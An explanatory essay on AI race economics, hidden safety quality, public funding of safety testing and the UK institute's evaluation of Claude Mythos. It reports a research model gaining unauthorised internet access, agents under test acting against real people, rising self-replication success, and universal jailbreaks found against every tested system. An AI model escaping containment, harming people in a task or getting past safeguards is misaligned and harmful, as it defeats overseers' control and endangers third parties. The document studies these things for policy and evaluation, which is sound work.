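Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the threat of a catastrophe, however large, need not stop developers from deploying. Tan assumes that there are two developers, that the winner takes nearly everything, that deployment is irreversible, and that a catastrophe hurts both equally, whichever of them causes it. The harm from a catastrophe therefore counts equally against deploying and waiting, so it does not affect the choice between them. Tan calls the result a "suicide region", a range of conditions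 in which rational developers deploy although they expect to lose by it. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because developers expect to lose by deploying under more conditions but have no more reason to wait.

A small change to the payoff table produces a similar result. Suppose the chance of disaster is the same whether one firm rushes or both do. If its rival is already rushing and the chance of disaster is 20%, a firm can expect $40bn from rushing and $16bn from taking care. If the chance is 90%, it can expect $5bn from rushing and $2bn from taking care. Rushing always earns more because the firm's own care no longer makes anyone safer.

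If the rival is still careful, though, the danger does affect a firm's choice. At a 40% chance of disaster, rushing against a careful rival pays $48bn, less than the $50bn from being careful. It is therefore stable for both firms to be careful, but also for both to rush. This helps explain why Tan disagrees with Abraham, Kavner and Moon, whose 2025 model found that cooperation can be stable when the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. As Tan points out, they model the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan's players are already racing. Tan's starting point looks more realistic for AI companies in 2026, but the assumption of a single irreversible deployment does not, since developers release models every few months and can change course between releases.

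Tan finds two remedies. One is to share the prize, so that coming second is less bad. The other is private liability, which works because it falls only on the player that deploys and so doesn't cancel out. To close the region completely, the liability has to equal both players' combined loss, which no company could pay after a catastrophe. Tan replies that a developer can't know in advance whether a failure will be survivable, so the threat of paying for survivable failures also discourages unsurvivable ones. This is a fair point when the two kinds of failure have a common cause.

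### What rivals can see of each other

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask why coordination is so difficult. Their September paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), asks when two firms would slow down without government involvement.

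In the September model, each firm can change its speed of development at any time, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Safety research advances at a constant speed g, between zero and one. There is no danger while safety research can handle the leading firm's capabilities. Beyond that point, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits, and the risk rises or stays the same as the gap widens. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability increases. "Pacing" means keeping level with safety research.

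There are three cases, depending on the effective hazard, which summarises how dangerous a race would be.

- If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race and can't sustain permanent pacing.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium, and a race that continues regardless of what anyone does is not.
- In between, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would earn more if both slowed down, but a firm that slows down against a committed racer only loses its lead. If safety research moved at 0.9 of full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller hazard would be enough to sustain restraint. High risk deters these firms, unlike Tan's, because a leader that slows down reduces the hazard and its rival can respond by slowing down too.

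So far, each firm is assumed to see the other's progress. In a second version, a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys the model after a fixed delay, so a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival reacts. If the delay is six months and a firm doing safety research progresses at half of full speed, the lead is worth three months of full-speed work. When the hazard is in a middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. The UK institute's complaint that companies use their strongest models internally for months before release therefore matters for competition as well as safety.

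Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator embedded in each company, such as METR, a group that tests frontier models, could shorten the delay. This is one way inspection could change the incentive to race without fines. Rivals have to learn the result, however, so an institute that reports only to the developer it tested would not reassure them.

More openness doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that can't restart once they stop, and each suspects that the other may be a fanatic who will never stop. If firms are very slow to notice that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. But when trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse at first, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Early stopping becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

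These results seem to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that openness increases danger. The difference depends mostly on what firms can do with the information. In a single contest, news that a rival is close can only make the leader more reckless. When firms can keep adjusting, such news also lets each firm check that the others are holding back. A published ranking of model capabilities could encourage recklessness, whereas regular inspection of how fast each company is moving is closer to what Fudenberg and Koh have in mind.

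### How much difference a common rule could make

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the race with a model of three labs. The model covers a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use for capability research. 5% goes to safety, and the rest goes to serving customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab knows more about how to control each level of capability when it reaches it. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all three. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but doesn't guarantee it.

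Takeoff lasts 18 months when the labs race, and 69 months under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| One lab slows to the common rule's share, rivals respond | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for its rivals | 57% |
| Three labs race, each with 25% on safety | 75% | 53.6% |
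| Common rule that delays takeoff by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Gan takes the 75% in the first row as an input from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It reflects the group's judgement about one scenario. When Gan runs the model with 25% instead, the common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points rather than 69.

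The difference between racing and the common rule comes from how much danger a month of delay must remove to justify waiting. Gan discounts the future at 0.25% a month, so under the common rule a month's delay is worthwhile if it removes at least 0.25 percentage points of cumulative hazard, a measure of the total danger over the takeoff. A racing lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, which triples the threshold to 0.75 points. The risk of losing the prize adds another 7.5 points. A racing lab therefore waits only if a month removes about 8.3 points of hazard, 33 times as much as under the common rule.

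Gan got the 7.5 by assuming that racing labs would spend 50% on research and then choosing the contest strength that would make them do so. It shows how much the prize would have to matter if labs went this fast for commercial reasons, and shouldn't be taken as a measurement of how strong competition is. A lab might also go fast because its leaders believe it is safer than its rivals. At 0.06% of computing power, the common rule is very close to a halt in capability research. It is easier to imagine a government adopting the version with a 12-month limit on delay, but that version still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe in this scenario.

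The third row matters most for testing. If audits pushed every lab to raise the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Under a common rule, the same safety share would bring the chance down to 4.1%. Racing labs lose part of the benefit because they respond to better safety by going faster. In another of Gan's calculations, safety research becomes 25% more productive. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 63% if the labs kept to their old speed, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66%.

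Gan's model probably exaggerates this response. Its labs can spend 25% on safety and 75% on research, with nothing left for customers, only because Gan omits customer revenue from their payoffs. A real company with investors and bills to pay would not go that far, though the direction of the effect seems right. An audit can make a lab take more care at any given speed, but it doesn't change what the lab gains by getting ahead. Gan makes this criticism of the White House Accord of September 2026, in which six companies accepted audits but no limit on speed.

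Gan also finds that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule, since none of them could get ahead. In practice, labs publish their findings late and incompletely, and the model doesn't account for foreign rivals and criminals who would also read them.

### Developers that slowed down alone

OpenAI slowed down by itself twice in 2026, although a simple reading of the payoff table implies that no developer ever should. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). When frontier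 training resumed, it ran without live internet access.

These pauses are evidence against the idea that competition makes restraint impossible. But they were short, and even in the models a short pause barely reduces a developer's chance of winning. With Gan's figures, a lab that was level with two rivals and then lost two weeks would see its chance fall from 33.3% to about 32.6%. A company that had just found a hole in its own containment could easily accept that loss, if only because an escaped model might damage the company first. A six-month pause by one developer while its rivals carried on would be much harder to reconcile with the models.

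Limiting who can buy a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, may not slow the race between developers at all, because a company can still use the model internally to build the next one.

The models differ on how rivals respond when one developer slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible commitment to caution can make competitors slow down too and leave everyone better off. In Gan's main case, rivals slow only part of the way, and one lab's restraint achieves 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs. Gan also finds that rivals may respond to a small slowdown by speeding up if the prize is small compared with what each lab keeps anyway. In both papers, the commitment has to be believable, and a pause that the company can end whenever it likes is a weak commitment.

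### Why companies ask for rules

In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means developing AI capabilities more slowly so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. Critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, have warned that government intervention could mostly protect the companies already in the lead.

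The race models suggest a less suspicious reason for companies to support regulation. In the payoff table, a rule that makes both firms careful raises each firm's expected payoff from $40bn to $50bn without giving either an advantage over the other, so a firm that cares only about profit would support it. The same firm could consistently keep rushing until the rule took effect. Bueno de Mesquita argues in the University of Chicago article that companies may support regulation because common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. That would explain how company leaders can warn about AI while investing billions in it.

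But each firm would gain even more, $72bn, from a rule that slowed only its rival. So the critics have reason to look closely at what a company proposes. Such proposals are harder to judge because fewer competitors often means less danger in these models. With Gan's baseline figures, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. A rule that kept newcomers out could therefore make the race safer while raising the leading companies' profits, although customers would probably pay more.

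In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a firm that is ahead eventually slows down and lets the other catch up, even though it gives up some profit by doing so. A company that asks for a slowdown but wants to keep its lead is asking for better terms than the leading firm gets in that equilibrium.

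## Why buyers cannot see safety and why too little testing is done

Customers could offset some of the pressure to race by rewarding careful developers, but only if they could tell which developers were careful. According to premise 3, they mostly can't, and too little money is spent on finding out.

### Hidden quality

The owner of a used car knows whether it is a lemon, meaning a bad car, but buyers can't tell, so they offer the same price for any car. Akerlof (1970) explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* that owners of good cars then keep them, which lowers the average quality of the cars on sale, so buyers offer less. In Akerlof's example, buyers value every car 50% more than its owner does, so every car should be sold. But at a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. If those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners, they are worth an average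 of $750 to buyers, who won't pay $1,000. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars are sold.

AI developers choose how safe to make their models, so the problem takes a slightly different form. In an invented example, buyers would pay $20 more for a subscription to a model they knew to be safe, and safety costs the seller $12 per subscription. Half the sellers make safe models, but buyers cannot tell which half, so they pay every seller $10 extra. The table shows a seller's gain or loss per subscription, compared with selling a model that everyone knows to be unsafe.

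| | Buyers can't tell | Credible test costing $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller makes its model safe | −$2 | $3 |
| Seller doesn't | $10 | $0 |

Without a test, each seller gains $12 by dropping safety. Once they all do, the extra $10 disappears as well, and buyers can't get a safe product they would have paid for. Having only a few sellers doesn't solve this. If two sellers both make safe models and one drops safety, the premium falls from $20 to $10, but that seller saves $12 and so gains $2.

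A test that buyers trust brings the safe model back to the market, provided the test costs less than $8 per subscription, which is the difference between what safety is worth to buyers and what it costs to provide. A $40m evaluation would cost a large developer with ten million subscriptions $4 per subscription, but it would cost a start-up with a hundred thousand $400 per subscription. An expensive test therefore favours the biggest companies unless somebody else pays for it.

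Akerlof described several ways markets deal with hidden quality, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, but a guarantee against catastrophe is worth no more than the company behind it. Customers can punish a brand for recurring faults by leaving, but this doesn't work for a disaster that happens once. Licensing, as with doctors, depends on someone who can judge quality beforehand. The UK institute declines to certify models as safe. Canada may go further. *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, from the country's industry ministry, ISED, describes plans for a Trusted AI Certification and $50m to expand the Canadian institute.

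Real buyers don't behave quite like those in Akerlof's model. For *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) set up a small market in which people did tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. In each of ten rounds, they could hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them lemons. One group knew nothing about the quality of individual systems, a second saw each system's accuracy, and a third saw both its accuracy and a score for the quality of its data.

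People who saw no scores used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common. Bad systems therefore didn't drive buyers away, and a careless seller could have kept its customers. Showing the accuracy score alone improved people's choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. People who saw both scores had full information and avoided the lemons. The systems they used were right 90% of the time, but these people handed over only about 58% of their decisions and did about 20% worse than if they had handed over all of them. The experiment tested labels about accuracy, which users care about for their own sake, so it is weak evidence of how they would respond to a label about danger to strangers.

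### Why careful developers don't simply prove it

A well-known objection is that a developer with a safe model should want to prove it, and buyers can then infer that developers that stay silent have less safe models. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out this "unraveling" argument in 1981. The lecture *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (Autor, 2004) illustrates it with paintings.

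The paintings are worth anything from $0 to $100,000 to their owners, evenly spread, and buyers value each one 50% more than its owner does. Only the owners know which are good, but anyone can get a free and trustworthy appraisal. Suppose the owners of paintings worth $75,000 or more get one. The rest are worth $37,500 to their owners on average, so buyers will pay $56,250 for an unappraised painting. Owners who value their paintings at more than that now want an appraisal too, which lowers the price of the remaining paintings to about $42,000, and so on. In the end, only the owner of a worthless painting has no reason to get an appraisal.

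If AI worked like this, buyers could learn about hidden quality without the state's help. Cost alone doesn't explain well why they can't. When Autor charges $5,000 for an appraisal, owners of paintings worth $10,000 or more still pay for one. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) similarly finds, in a more general model, that unraveling fails only when the cost of disclosure outweighs the benefit. For a company with billions in revenue, a safety evaluation probably doesn't cost that much.

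AI customers often have no equivalent of the trustworthy appraisal. A developer can publish its own test results, but customers lack the access and expertise to check them, and Erlei and colleagues point out that sellers can highlight flattering benchmarks while under-reporting safety risks. An outside evaluator can make the developer's claims more credible, depending partly on who pays it, but the public has to hear about the result. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which considers outside evaluators working inside a developer, notes that if they publish nothing, outsiders can't judge the scope or quality of the review and the developer faces no public pressure to fix serious problems. It suggests giving developers a limited time to point out errors and ask for redactions, while the evaluator keeps editorial control. A state institute's results need to be public for the same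 reasons. A confidential report may help a developer repair its model, but it doesn't let a careful developer prove anything to customers.

Some results are also dangerous to publish. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute argues for openness by default but would withhold three kinds of material:

- test questions and answers about building weapons or carrying out cyberattacks
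- methods for getting past a model's safeguards, which would amount to a "step-by-step adversarial playbook"
- a large share of ordinary test questions, because developers' later models may otherwise train on them.

A developer may therefore have a good reason to withhold details about safety. But a careless developer can claim as easily as a careful one that the details are too sensitive to release, and a buyer can't tell which of them is hiding something. ISED's answer is to write for three audiences, with a safe summary for the public, more detail for trusted governments and evaluators, and everything the developer needs to make repairs. Buyers can then trust the public summary only as much as they trust the body that has read the rest.

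The unraveling argument also depends on sellers knowing the quality of what they sell. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that if some sellers don't know, those with bad news can keep quiet, because buyers can't tell them apart from the sellers who don't know. In AI, this ignorance is partly a choice. A developer that has never tested whether its model can help design a pathogen can truthfully say it has no evidence that the model can.

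Finally, buyers have to understand the results and be suspicious when there are none. ISED gives the example of a model that gets 83 out of 100 test questions right. Its score on a fresh set of similar questions could plausibly fall between 74 and 89, so a rival's 87 is not good evidence that the rival is better. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested suspicion in a simple laboratory game. Players with private information revealed it when it was good and withheld it when it was bad. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback. Chatbot buyers get plenty of feedback about a chatbot's mistakes, but hardly any about its potential to cause a catastrophe.

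### Disclosure laws

Governments can require developers to disclose safety information. California's S.B. 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a plan for managing serious risks, and to report safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500m in annual revenue. They will also have to publish frameworks, and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is $1m, about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

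In the subscription example, a law like this makes every seller publish a plan. That helps only if buyers can tell which sellers follow their plans, and a published plan is not much evidence either way. Whistleblower protection may help more than it seems to, because employees are often the only people who know that a company is ignoring its own rules. Incident reports arrive only after something has gone wrong.

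A duty to reveal bad news can also discourage a company from looking for it. If a worrying result means a report to the state, bad press and possibly a lawsuit, a developer might prefer a less thorough test. A law can deal with this by requiring tests as well as disclosure, but then somebody has to decide which tests are good enough.

Evidence on disclosure for simpler products is moderately encouraging. Erlei and colleagues report in their review that prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and moved customers to the cleaner ones. (The restaurants' national association had opposed compulsory grades in Los Angeles County, which suggests that most restaurants did not expect to gain from disclosure.) Public report cards also changed how hospitals and doctors behaved, but partly by leading them to choose which patients to treat. Nobody can yet inspect a frontier model for dangerous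 abilities as confidently as an inspector can check a kitchen for dirt, so a disclosure law would reveal less about AI safety.

### Knowledge that everyone waits for

A company that develops a safety test can't keep most of the benefit. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) apply this public-good argument to AI safety as a whole in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a report from Oxford University's Martin School. They note that the researchers and computing power it requires are still scarce resources.

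Suppose a reliable method of detecting hidden abilities would cost $30m to develop and save each of five developers $10m. The method would be worth $50m to them together, but none of them would pay for it alone. If four of them split the bill, they would pay $7.5m each and still come out ahead, but each would rather be the fifth, which gets the same saving without paying.

Five companies could probably solve this by signing a contract under which each pays $6m if the others do, so free-riding among developers doesn't by itself show that the state has to pay. The case for state funding is stronger when much of the benefit goes to people outside the contract. If the method cost $80m and also spared outsiders $500m of harm, it would be worth having, but the five developers would be right, on commercial grounds, not to fund it.

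It is hard to say how large the shortfall is. The Indian Express reports that worldwide spending on AI safety is tiny compared with spending on building and selling AI. That alone doesn't prove safety spending is too low, because it doesn't show whether useful projects are going unfunded. The UK AI Security Institute has paid for several things that a company would struggle to charge for. It released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for free in April 2024, and dozens of ready-made tests that November. In February 2026 a fund that it runs with partners, then worth £27m, announced grants to 60 projects on alignment, which is research into making AI systems do what people intend.

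Sharing everything would be a mistake, however, partly because some material helps attackers. Blomquist and colleagues also describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which work that makes AI safer also makes it more powerful. For example, better understanding of a model's inner workings can help people both supervise it and build riskier applications. They think some safety work is fairly easy to separate from work that makes AI more powerful, including monitoring tools, test protocols, incident plans and shutdown mechanisms. They find alignment research, reliability improvements and methods for supervising very capable systems harder to separate, and suggest sharing these through trusted intermediaries or releasing the principles without the sensitive technical details.

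The paradox affects funding as well as secrecy. Work that makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell, so developers have a commercial reason to pay for it. Markets are most likely to underfund work with no commercial use, such as a test that can only reveal problems. A public funder that wants to add to what developers already fund should therefore favour the separable work, which is also safer to publish.

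Blomquist and colleagues have doubts about treating safety as a global public good. This could dilute the responsibility of the few companies and states that create most of the danger. It could also discourage private research if companies expect to have to give away what they discover.

### Countries that wait for each other

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing. It published findings six days later, and security experts cited them widely, The Indian Express reports. Every other country benefited without paying for the test. Britain has put £360m (about $480m) into its institute, while the American centre was due to receive about $10m in 2026. The figures cover different periods, and the small American budget may reflect politics more than a decision to rely on Britain. Still,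 a finance minister elsewhere could reasonably question paying to test a model that Britain has already tested.

One reason for a country to do its own testing is that some of the benefits aren't shared. A country with its own testers gets early access to models, private warnings for its security agencies and some influence over standards. Blomquist and colleagues note that a state can be what the economist Mancur Olson called a "privileged group", with enough resources and enough to gain that it will provide a public good whatever others do. Britain may be in that position. Another reason is that even a good test in one country doesn't cover everything that matters in another, since safeguards that work in English may fail in Kiswahili.

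The International Network of AI Safety Institutes exists partly to divide this work. It began in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India have institutes but are not listed as members. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

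Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have run three joint tests. The United States, Britain and Singapore led the first, a pilot that the network described in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The second, in early 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reports in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, which Seah, Zheng and colleagues describe in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), examined agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. One strand tested whether two models, working in nine languages, would commit fraud or leak private information. In one task, the model had to post a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, and native speakers checked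 the translations. Britain led a separate strand on cyberattacks. The United States is not listed as a participant in the second or third test.

Seah and colleagues say the aim was to learn how to test agents, and that the results for particular models, which they call A and B, were secondary. In July 2026 the network finished its first best-practice document, on automated tests of language models. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the document covers choosing a test's objectives, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability and keeping proper records.

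These are public goods that a small country can use without rebuilding them. They make testing cheaper, but they don't settle who should test the next frontier model or who should see the results. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that it is in the interest of the British and American institutes to share some categories of information with the network, withhold others and decide some case by case. In February 2026 the network still listed what to share as an open question, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. In the same month NIST (2026) wrote that the American centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions, which is to be expected of a national body but also limits how freely it will share.

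### Informing and compelling

A credible test works in the subscription example because buyers want safety for themselves. Now suppose a safeguard that stops a model from helping someone attack strangers costs $12 per subscription and spares outsiders $50 of expected harm, but buyers would pay only $2 more for it. Even if a perfect test were free and everybody read the results, the developer would be $10 better off without the safeguard. To change the developer's decision, a court, an insurer, a regulator or a large customer would have to make it cost at least $10 more per subscription to leave the safeguard out.

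Outsiders can use test results even if they have no power over the developer. A hospital that learns a new model can exploit a certain kind of software flaw can repair its own systems before an attacker exploits them. This prevents some harm, but the hospital pays for the repair and the developer's incentives don't change. Publishing the results can also create new pressure on the developer if voters or legislators read them and get angry enough.

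Germany's National Security Council resolved in June 2026 to create an AI security institute, and the country now has to decide what powers to give it. A public debate about whether criminals could use Mythos against German banks drew wider attention to the issue. Four cities are competing to host the institute, but Wählisch (2026) argues in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that its location matters far less than its mandate, its relationship with other agencies and what happens when its researchers discover a serious risk. If the institute gets no powers of its own, some other German or European authority would have to be told about the risk and have the legal power to act on it.

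## What a state institute does when it tests a model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and six days later the UK institute, AISI, published the results of a test of how well the model could carry out cyberattacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes most stages of a state evaluation, so this section follows it from start to finish and draws on other AISI tests for the stages it leaves out.

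### Choosing a threat

An evaluation begins with a guess about how a model could do serious harm. For cyberattacks, the institute cares less about a model's knowledge than about whether it can carry out dozens of steps in sequence, from exploring a network to taking control of every machine on it.

In 2023 the institute tested models mostly by asking chatbots questions. It then moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) reports that challenges adapted from public competitions were too simple for advanced models and left out the defenders who would be watching for an attack. The institute therefore started building cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack.

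Real incidents can also suggest a threat to test for. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the institute built a test modelled on recent cases of AI systems attacking real open-source software projects, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). This approach helps find known problems in a new model but is unlikely to find problems that no earlier model has had.

### Agreeing access

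Developers give the institute access voluntarily, so the two sides have to agree on terms. The terms matter because testers can mistake a model's refusal to answer for an inability to answer.

| Access | What testers can learn | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What an ordinary customer can get from the model | Refusals hide ability |
| Version with safeguards reduced | What an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards | Doesn't show how hard it is to get past them |
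| Internal documents and the model's written reasoning | How the safeguards work and why the model acted as it did | The developer chooses what to show |
| Downloadable model | Nearly everything, including how the model behaves after retraining | Available only if the developer publishes the model, and then attackers have it too |

OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical laboratory knowledge that someone making a biological weapon would need. The model got 63% right, well below the 80% that experts scored. But it refused to answer many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, its score rose to 90%. The model's real ability is somewhere between these two scores, and testers would need a version that doesn't refuse to find out where.

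The UK institute usually reaches a model through the developer's programming interface, sometimes before release and sometimes with different safeguards from the public version. It often can't retrain the model, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, although someone who stole the model could. Developers may give testers of safeguards some inside knowledge. OpenAI, for example, let four private firms see which layer of its defences had blocked a request, so that they could look for weak points more systematically.

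More realistic access can also be more dangerous. According to OpenAI, the institute turned on live internet access in one test so that AI agents could work as a human attacker would. In the August 2026 incident, agents under test acted against real people and organisations. The institute ran its next big cyber test without internet access.

### Building the tasks and drawing out ability

The institute tested Mythos on capture-the-flag challenges and on two cyber ranges. By that spring its set of short cyber tasks contained 95 challenges at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The main range, called The Last Ones, simulates a company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over.

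For biology and chemistry, the institute wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. It also asks models to write full laboratory instructions and to work out from a photograph what went wrong with an experiment.

A low score may only mean that the testers didn't get the best out of the model. They try to rule this out through elicitation, such as giving the model more computing power or improving its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and break a job into parts. In one experiment, the institute's staff spent two weeks improving a scaffold and raised the same model's success rate on cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved version also needed only about 13% as much text processing to reach a 25% success rate.

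On The Last Ones, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos was still making progress when it reached that limit, so the published result is a minimum, and an attacker who used more tokens might do better.

### Scoring against people

Mythos solved 73% of the expert-level challenges. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. Mythos completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

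These numbers mean little without a human comparison. The institute estimated, but did not measure, the 20 hours that a skilled person would need for The Last Ones. Its comparisons in biology and chemistry are firmer, because people with doctorates or similar experience answered the same questions. They scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. AISI reports that the best models beat the biology experts by about 60%, which means that the models scored about 61% and still got many questions wrong.

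The result also depends on which experts the testers compare the model with. On a set of virology questions that OpenAI uses, the average expert scored 22%, but the company sets its warning line at about 31%, roughly what the best fifth of experts reach. A model that scored 25% would beat the average expert without crossing the line.

The institute uses a language model to mark long written answers out of ten, and a mark below five means the answer lacks at least one essential step. Staff have tried some of the instructions in these answers in a real laboratory to check that the marks were valid.

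### How much a run of failures proves

The same model can succeed on one try and fail on the next, so testers repeat each task. Suppose that a model fails 50 times out of 50. If its true success rate is p, the chance of that happening is

(1 − p)^50

If the true success rate is about 5.8%, the chance of 50 failures in a row is 5%. So after 50 straight failures, testers still can't rule out a true success rate of up to about 6% at the usual 95% level of confidence. Dividing three by the number of tries gives roughly this upper limit. To get it down to 1%, testers need about 300 failures in a row.

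The Trends Report generally used ten tries per task. A model that fails all ten could still have a true success rate of up to 26% on that task. Averaging over many tasks makes the overall score more reliable than the result for any single task, but it doesn't help much if the concern is one particular dangerous task.

Low success rates matter because attackers can try again. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). This assumes that the tries are independent and that the attacker can recognise a success. The second assumption is reasonable for breaking into a computer, where the attacker either gets in or doesn't, but less so for a pathogen recipe, because checking each version would take weeks in a laboratory.

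Small samples can also suggest an improvement that isn't real. In May 2026 a newer version of Mythos completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. If the two versions were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least this wide more than a third of the time. The stronger evidence of improvement is that the newer version also completed the institute's other range, Cooling Tower, which no model had done before (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

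### Testing the safeguards

The institute tests what a model can do separately from how well its safeguards hold. To test the safeguards, staff pose as attackers and try to get answers that the company's own rules forbid. For every system it had tested by December 2025, the institute had found a universal jailbreak, which is a method that works across many kinds of harmful request.

Every system fails eventually, so the institute measures how much work it takes to break one. One system released in 2024 or 2025 took an expert about ten minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Another, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new method. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this "roughly a 40-fold improvement" between generations of models. That is too generous, because the comparison covers only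 two systems and one subject, biological misuse, which is among the best defended. AISI itself stresses that basic, widely known methods broke some other recent systems.

More capable models were not much harder to break. In data from a public competition, ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The institute concluded that resistance depended on how much effort the company had put into its defences. This fits the economic argument for state testing, because building a better model doesn't automatically produce safeguards, and someone has to decide to pay for them.

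### Reporting, retesting and publishing

The institute tells developers privately about weaknesses in their safeguards, so that they can fix them before attackers find out. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that until late 2025 the institute shared its results mostly with companies and other parts of government. The institute has to retest models because developers keep changing them, even after release. The two versions of Mythos, for example, came only about a month apart.

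The Trends Report, published on 18 December 2025, doesn't name the models or companies behind its results, and it leaves out details of the most dangerous tasks. A minister can use it to see where AI is heading, but a buyer can't use it to find out which developer is careful. The results of the 2026 tests of Mythos and OpenAI's models do name the model, which makes them more useful to buyers, although the tests mostly measure ability rather than how careful the developer was.

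### What the UK institute has found

The Trends Report draws on two years of tests of more than 30 models.

| Test | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks for someone early in their career | Under 9% success (late 2023) | About 50% |
| Software tasks that take an expert over an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Simplified steps towards a model copying itself to other computers | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% |

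The institute also studied whether a frontier model helped people who were not scientists write instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds of writing workable instructions were 4.7 times higher for people who used the model than for people who had only the internet, with a margin of error from 2.8 to 7.9. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, those odds would mean that 54% of the model group succeeded, not 94%. Writing instructions is easier than carrying them out, but the institute says that novices in its internal studies managed hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

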